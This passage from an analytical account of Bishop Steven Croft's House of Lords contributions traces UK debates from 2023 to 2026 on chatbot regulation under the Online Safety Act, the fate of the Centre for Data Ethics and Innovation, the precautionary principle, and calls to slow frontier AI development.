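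On 6 July, Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat, warned that if the main platforms suppressed ordinary teenage banter, teenagers would move to services that ignored Ofcom. He gave the example of a craze for eating laundry detergent capsules, which had made children ill but had since become a joke about stupidity. A platform would have to judge whether a post encouraged the craze or joked about it. Allan still voted for Amendment 35, so worries about policing content did not necessarily lead peers to oppose rules on design.

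The objection about vague terms was harder for Croft to answer. He had signed an amendment to protect children from misinformation and disinformation, which some peers called political terms. Croft replied that they were "fundamentally ethical terms" and cited the commandment against bearing false witness. This only partly answered the objection, because the commandment fits disinformation, which is deliberate, better than misinformation, which people often spread believing it to be true. It also doesn't settle who decides what is false, which is presumably why the peers called the terms political.

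Other peers were concerned about the burden on services such as Wikipedia and the mapping site Streetmap, and did not want the bill to cover them. Baroness Harding, one of Kidron's Conservative allies, preferred to judge every service by its risk. In her view, Wikipedia posed no risk to children as it stood, but might if it added automatic scrolling. That approach fits the argument about functionality well. It still leaves a good deal of work for the companies and charities that must carry out assessments, and *Free expression online*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, describes the Act's duties as "extensive".

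Croft also asked whether the Department for Education gave third parties access to pupils' records, and whether it charged them. In a written answer in April 2024, Barran, by then an education minister, said that the department charged no fee and shared such data only where this was "lawful, secure and ethical", but she did not say who received it.

### How the Act dealt with chatbots

Within three years, chatbots provided a practical test of whether the legislation was future-proof, a question raised in July 2023. The Act's main category is the "user-to user service", which section 3 defines as one where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A chatbot that each person talks to alone does not fit this definition, because the provider's system writes the replies and other users need not see them. A chatbot inside a social network, or one that searches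 the web, may still fall under the Act.

Ofcom faced this limit when people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to create sexualised images without consent, mostly of women and children. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to address the scandal because of how the Act applied to chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*.

So the bill had not been future-proof, and Ofcom did not have enough power. Parliament could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the technology, since Croft had mentioned ChatGPT almost nine months before the bill became law. The functionality wording he had fought for did not help, because it binds only services that the Act covers. The wider scope he had supported on 25 April 2023 would have helped much more.

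Kidron tried to close the gap through the Crime and Policing Bill. One of her amendments, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), proposed making it an offence to supply a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism or threatening national security, or one whose provider had not assessed it for that risk. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. She cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks in the United States.

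Croft spoke in support of the amendments on 18 March 2026. He warned of a "tsunami of harm" and said the amendments simply applied the precautionary principle, which he had invoked for AI as a whole in July 2023. He again used the examples of the car, the aeroplane and the washing machine. He said he could not imagine how the minister could argue against the amendments, according to Church in Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

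There were serious arguments against the amendments. The offence quoted above did not require a supplier to know what its chatbot would produce, and it covered content that "encourages activity which threatens public safety", a phrase at least as vague as "misinformation". Ministers also argued that the amendments would miss image generators and chatbot toys, as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* records. They preferred to take a power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulations. Kidron objected that this power covered only illegal content, did not define a chatbot and did nothing about enforcement, which had so far produced a single fine of £55,000.

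The Lords approved the chatbot amendments that day (law firm RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). The Commons rejected the new offences on 14 April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). Two days later Kidron asked peers to insist on them. Lord Hanson of Flint, for the government, said that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about how best to do it.

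The bill became law on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. The law gave Croft a route to binding rules on chatbots, though the detail depended on later regulations, and ministers had to report on progress by December 2026. It also gave ministers the kind of power that had troubled him in 2023. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Tech Policy Press that the power let ministers add as many unforeseen new rules as they wanted.

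## Advanced AI, the loss of the ethics board and the call to slow down

The rules on chatbots apply to products that companies already offer to the public. Croft was slower to take up the separate question of whether governments should restrain the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2018 he told peers that "we are a generation away and probably more" from risks such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He was more worried about present harms. By July 2026 he was asking ministers to help slow AI down.

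### The debate of 24 July 2023

ChatGPT made the long-term question about AI respectable in Parliament. In June 2023 Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a former Bishop of Oxford, tabled an oral question on what ministers were doing to reach a global agreement on advanced AI, as Parallel Parliament records. A month later Lord Ravensdale, an independent peer and engineer, opened a take-note debate on advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. He thought events had partly overtaken the government's March White Paper, and suggested that ministers at least put its five principles into law.

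In a speech of about four minutes, Croft said the question was "not primarily one of assessing risk and developing regulation", because both had to rest on ethics. He asked whether the new technologies would bring greater equality, dignity and creativity, or "human enslavement to algorithms", concentrated wealth and passive consumption. Nobody can answer that question by assessing risk, because people have to decide what counts as a good outcome before they can measure the danger of missing it.

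Croft relied on *Redemptor Hominis* (1979), John Paul II's first encyclical, which said that humanity had come to fear what it produces, and that technical progress demands a proportional development of morals, which always seems to lag behind. Croft found a similar lag in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* by Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who studies how companies profit from personal data. She wrote that people had "yet to invent the politics" that would assert their right to a human future. Croft concluded that engineers alone should not design the new institutions, which needed "rich dialogue across society".

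Neither writer was discussing language models, so the argument did not depend on any forecast about AGI. That protected it from the charge of hype but also made it very general. A gap between technology and ethics exists for almost any invention, and Croft offered no test for when the gap was wide enough to justify holding back a particular system.

Croft asked the minister what place the government gave to ethics, the humanities and civil society, and what it planned for the CDEI, which had "slipped ever further from the centre of the Government's thinking". He asked how civil society would take part in regulation and in the international summit on AI safety that autumn. He also asked ministers to stress their commitment to the precautionary principle, the view that a serious risk of harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved the harm.

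The next speaker, the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron, devoted his speech to human extinction. He said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had predicted that systems able to disempower humanity might be possible within five to 20 years. Croft did not mention or revise his own 2018 estimate.

Harries came closest to turning Croft's argument into a proposal for an institution. He wanted a central body to watch for AI developments around the world and consider their legal and ethical implications. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, on which he had served, already does this for fertility treatment and embryo research, which it regulates. Its panel of scientists reports new developments to a committee, which considers the implications. Lord Clement-Jones agreed with Croft about adopting ethical principles but did "not believe that is enough",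 and predicted that the White Paper would produce only "toothless exhortation" from regulators, according to Parallel Parliament.

### What Camrose answered

Viscount Camrose replied for the government. Church in Parliament prints part of another peer's speech under his name, so the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament is more reliable. On ethics, he said the government's principles followed the OECD's and reflected ethical use through concepts such as fairness, transparency and accountability. He did not tell Croft who should work out what these values meant, and he said nothing about the humanities.

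He had a better answer on civil society, saying that more than 300 people, including representatives of civil society organisations and trade unions, had attended round tables and workshops on the White Paper, and that more than 400 organisations and individuals had sent written evidence. But he described the summit as a meeting of "key countries, as well as leading tech companies and researchers", without mentioning civil society.

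Croft had complained that the CDEI never gained an independent legal footing. To "reassure" him, Camrose said that ministers continued to collaborate with "colleagues across government", including the centre, which led work on trustworthy innovation. By calling the centre's staff colleagues, Camrose conceded Croft's point, probably without meaning to.

Camrose did not mention the precautionary principle. The closest he came was to call the White Paper a first step and say that the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed". This meant ministers would act only after a need appeared, whereas Croft wanted them to act beforehand.

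### The argument over precaution

Two other peers had backed the principle that afternoon. Lord Freyberg wanted it to guide the rules on AI in healthcare, and Lord Bassam of Brighton, speaking for the Labour opposition, said, "We need to adopt the precautionary principle." Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation whose proposals had shaped the Online Safety Bill, cited Bassam, Freyberg and Croft that September in evidence to the Lords inquiry into large language models.

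Carnegie UK added a method, which Croft's speech had lacked. It pointed out that an interdepartmental group of British officials on risk assessment had already developed a version of the principle in response to public alarm over BSE in cattle, genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Their version let risky science go ahead under close supervision while evidence of harm built up, so a company could carry on "at risk" instead of facing a ban. Carnegie UK called the government's work on AI "strangely a-historical" for ignoring this history, and thought the White Paper leaned towards waiting for clear evidence of harm.

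This deals with the complaint that precaution means prohibition. But it requires a supervisor who can see what developers are doing and intervene in time, and in 2023 no British regulator had that job for frontier models.

Opponents of restraint had different worries. Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, said it would be foolish to seek regulation that "scuppered" Britain's competitive edge, and wanted the country never to adopt the EU's "prescriptive and restrictive" approach. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the inquiry into language models, did not want "scaremongering about the future" to distract from current risks and opportunities. Croft had taken a similar position in 2018.

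Lord St John of Bletso, who had served with Croft on the AI committee, had just heard a podcast in which experts said that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control. He rejected the alarm because AGI was still theoretical, and he thought a moratorium was impossible. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records that Lord Kamall contrasted precaution with an "innovation principle" in a November 2024 debate.

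The economic objection has some force, because delay also harms people. Freyberg himself expected AI to bring earlier diagnosis and new drugs, and Croft never explained how he would weigh the loss of those benefits against the harms he feared. But Parliament can relax a law that proves too strict, whereas nobody could reverse the worst outcomes Fairfax described.

Lord Skidelsky, an economic historian, found the proposals for audits, liability and limits on computing power "very sensible and very difficult". He argued that no state would willingly stop funding research that promised it a military advantage, so a pause by one country would achieve little, and only international co-operation could end the race. Even committed supporters of precaution have to face this problem. Croft had no answer to it in 2023 but offered one in his final speech.

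### How the CDEI lost its board

In a written statement on 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, the minister for data, dropped the plan to put the CDEI on a statutory footing. He said the centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and that it would not report to Parliament separately from its department. He also announced a new advisory board, although several existing members stayed and the deputy chair, Edwina Dunn, became interim chair.

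The statement also changed the centre's primary role to "operationalising" the government's policy on data and AI. Whittingdale reasonably argued that two years of experience had shown organisations needed more active help to innovate responsibly. The centre was already running pilots in areas such as recruitment and social care, and Croft himself had asked for principles to be put into practice. But a body that exists to carry out government policy is poorly placed to criticise it. The centre also had no legal basis of its own and made no reports of its own to Parliament, so it had little protection if ministers lost interest.

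In the July 2023 debate the Labour peer Lord Browne of Ladyton referred to the centre's "apparently refreshed board". Camrose did not tell him that the members' terms would end within about two months. Croft then submitted his two written questions, and Camrose answered on 17 October that the board's fixed terms had ended in September. He said the centre would continue within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), producing tools, guidance and standards, and would draw on "a broader pool of expertise" from across the department (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023).

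The pool may have been broader, but it was the department's own, and Camrose did not say who would now give ministers ethical advice from outside. The government had also moved that year to dissolve the AI Council, which was supposed to help write the AI code. It therefore gave up two sources of outside advice while preparing to host the world's first major summit on AI safety. In February 2024 it renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, removing the word "ethics" from the title.

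### The King's Speech debates of 2023 and 2024

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Croft congratulated the Prime Minister on it in the Lords on 13 November, in a speech on AI and the climate. He called both "areas of existential risk in this and future decades", according to Church in Parliament's *King’s Speech Debate* (2023). Five years earlier he had said the gravest dangers of AI were at least a generation away. He did not explain why he had changed his mind or what he thought AI might destroy.

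He said the summit had been presented as a conversation with civil society, but he had "seen no evidence of this third key voice in the room". This was an overstatement, because independent research bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute attended. He had in mind a wider group, including trade unions, community groups and faith communities, and he asked how ministers would strengthen their part in the conversation. He did not ask for any particular limit on frontier models.

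In the next King's Speech, after Labour's election victory in July 2024, the new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Croft did not mention this when he spoke two days later, on 19 July. Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2024) shows that he concentrated on work, data and children. He wanted the employment bills to protect workers' autonomy and creativity as well as their pay, and he described two decades of "unregulated exploitation" of children by social media companies.

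He came near the subject of advanced AI in only one sentence, when he asked how the government would approach the risk of deploying "untried technologies that have the capacity to cause harm". He was applying the precautionary principle again, though he did not name it. But his question was about deployment and did not address the government's new promise, which concerned the companies that build the models. The omission was surprising because he had spoken of existential risk eight months earlier.

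### The promised AI bill

On 10 February 2025, when peers were questioning ministers about AI legislation, Croft used his supplementary question to ask about public trust. A government survey had found that 43% of people expected AI's impact to be positive and 33% expected it to be negative, and he asked what specific steps ministers would take to improve trust as they brought AI into institutions such as the NHS. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, mentioned high standards of data protection and some useful medical applications, including reading scans, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about improving public trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). Vallance did not name a new step, and Croft had not asked when the bill would appear.

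Croft does not seem to have tabled a question specifically on the safety of frontier AI. The Westminster Brief archive lists his contributions between July 2025 and June 2026, on subjects ranging from data centres to a cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, but no such question. Other peers did ask, including Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who asked in January 2026 what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that there was still debate about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

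The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Church in Parliament's *King’s Speech Debate* (2026) reports that Clement-Jones called its absence "all the more inexplicable" given falling public trust, and that the Conservative Lord Markham also complained about it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an exchange on 16 July in which a peer pointed out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, could not compel companies to co-operate. The minister preferred rules specific to each context and said, "we will legislate where we need to". When another peer asked whether an AI bill would give everyone more clarity, she promised only to look for gaps in the law.

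In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures against the risks of increasingly powerful AI. According to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, these included changes to legislation and a new response to incidents. The government also tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

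The clause would cover developers directly, unlike rules for each sector. But it would leave ministers to decide when to use the power, whereas the 2024 promise was to put requirements on the companies. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general AI law. He told the BBC that it could cut Britain off from the newest models and that no single country could pass one (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Nearly two and a half years after the promise, there was still no AI bill.

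### Croft's call for brakes in 2026

Croft eventually raised the missing legislation himself on 19 May 2026. He told peers there was "a massive hole in the centre of government policy" on online safety and relations with technology companies, and asked, "Where are the laws binding development on superintelligent AI?" Baroness Smith of Malvern replied for the government that existing regulators already covered most AI systems "at the point of use". She also mentioned new powers over chatbots and the AI Security Institute's work with frontier developers.

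Regulation at the point of use starts when a hospital, bank or school adopts a system. Croft had asked about the earlier stage, when a company is still building it. Of the measures Smith listed, the institute's work came closest to addressing his question, but it depended on the companies' co-operation.

On 5 June he said that AI development needed "the brake as well as the accelerator", a phrase he credited to one of the founders of the AI company Anthropic. He thought the main risk at the time was companies developing AI primarily for profit. He also wanted new public institutions, and gave the founding of the BBC a century earlier as an example of what a country could do with a new technology. Church in Parliament records that Markham replied that earlier inventions had created jobs nobody could have imagined, and that peers should ask what opportunities AI would bring.

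Croft partly answered Markham in his final speech, which he gave on 23 July 2026 (Lords Whips, 2026) in a debate on technology and national sovereignty that Baroness Kidron had secured. He argued that when AI displaced old markets and jobs so fast, new ones had "no time to grow". Public trust had no time to grow either, and institutions could not build the capacity to cope. The speed of change might therefore undermine its expected benefits. He did not think this pace was inevitable. He blamed companies' huge investments, which required massive returns within a short and shrinking time.

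According to the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*, every future-planning exercise Croft had read identified "growing existential risk". He used the term more loosely than Fairfax had. His list included risks to mental health, truth, relationships and patterns of work, and he did not mention human extinction. So his view of the long-term danger had clearly changed since 2018, but his main fear was not that machines would wipe people out. As in July 2023, he worried that technology was moving faster than society's ability to direct it.

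Croft saw only two sources of restraint. One was national sovereignty, with a clear ethical standard for judging each new development and investment. He said the UK had no such standard, and House of Lords Library (2026) partly supports him, as it found no explicit British strategy for digital sovereignty. He asked what the government was doing to show its "willingness to slow development to a manageable pace". The other source was a coalition of states, and he asked what ministers were doing to form one.

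The coalition was Croft's reply to the problem that Skidelsky had raised three years earlier. The objection that Reynolds made in December counts against a British law but not against the coalition, and it is almost an argument for an international law. Croft did not say which states should join, what they should limit or how they would check compliance. He also did not define a manageable pace, so a minister could have agreed with him without committing the government to slow anything.
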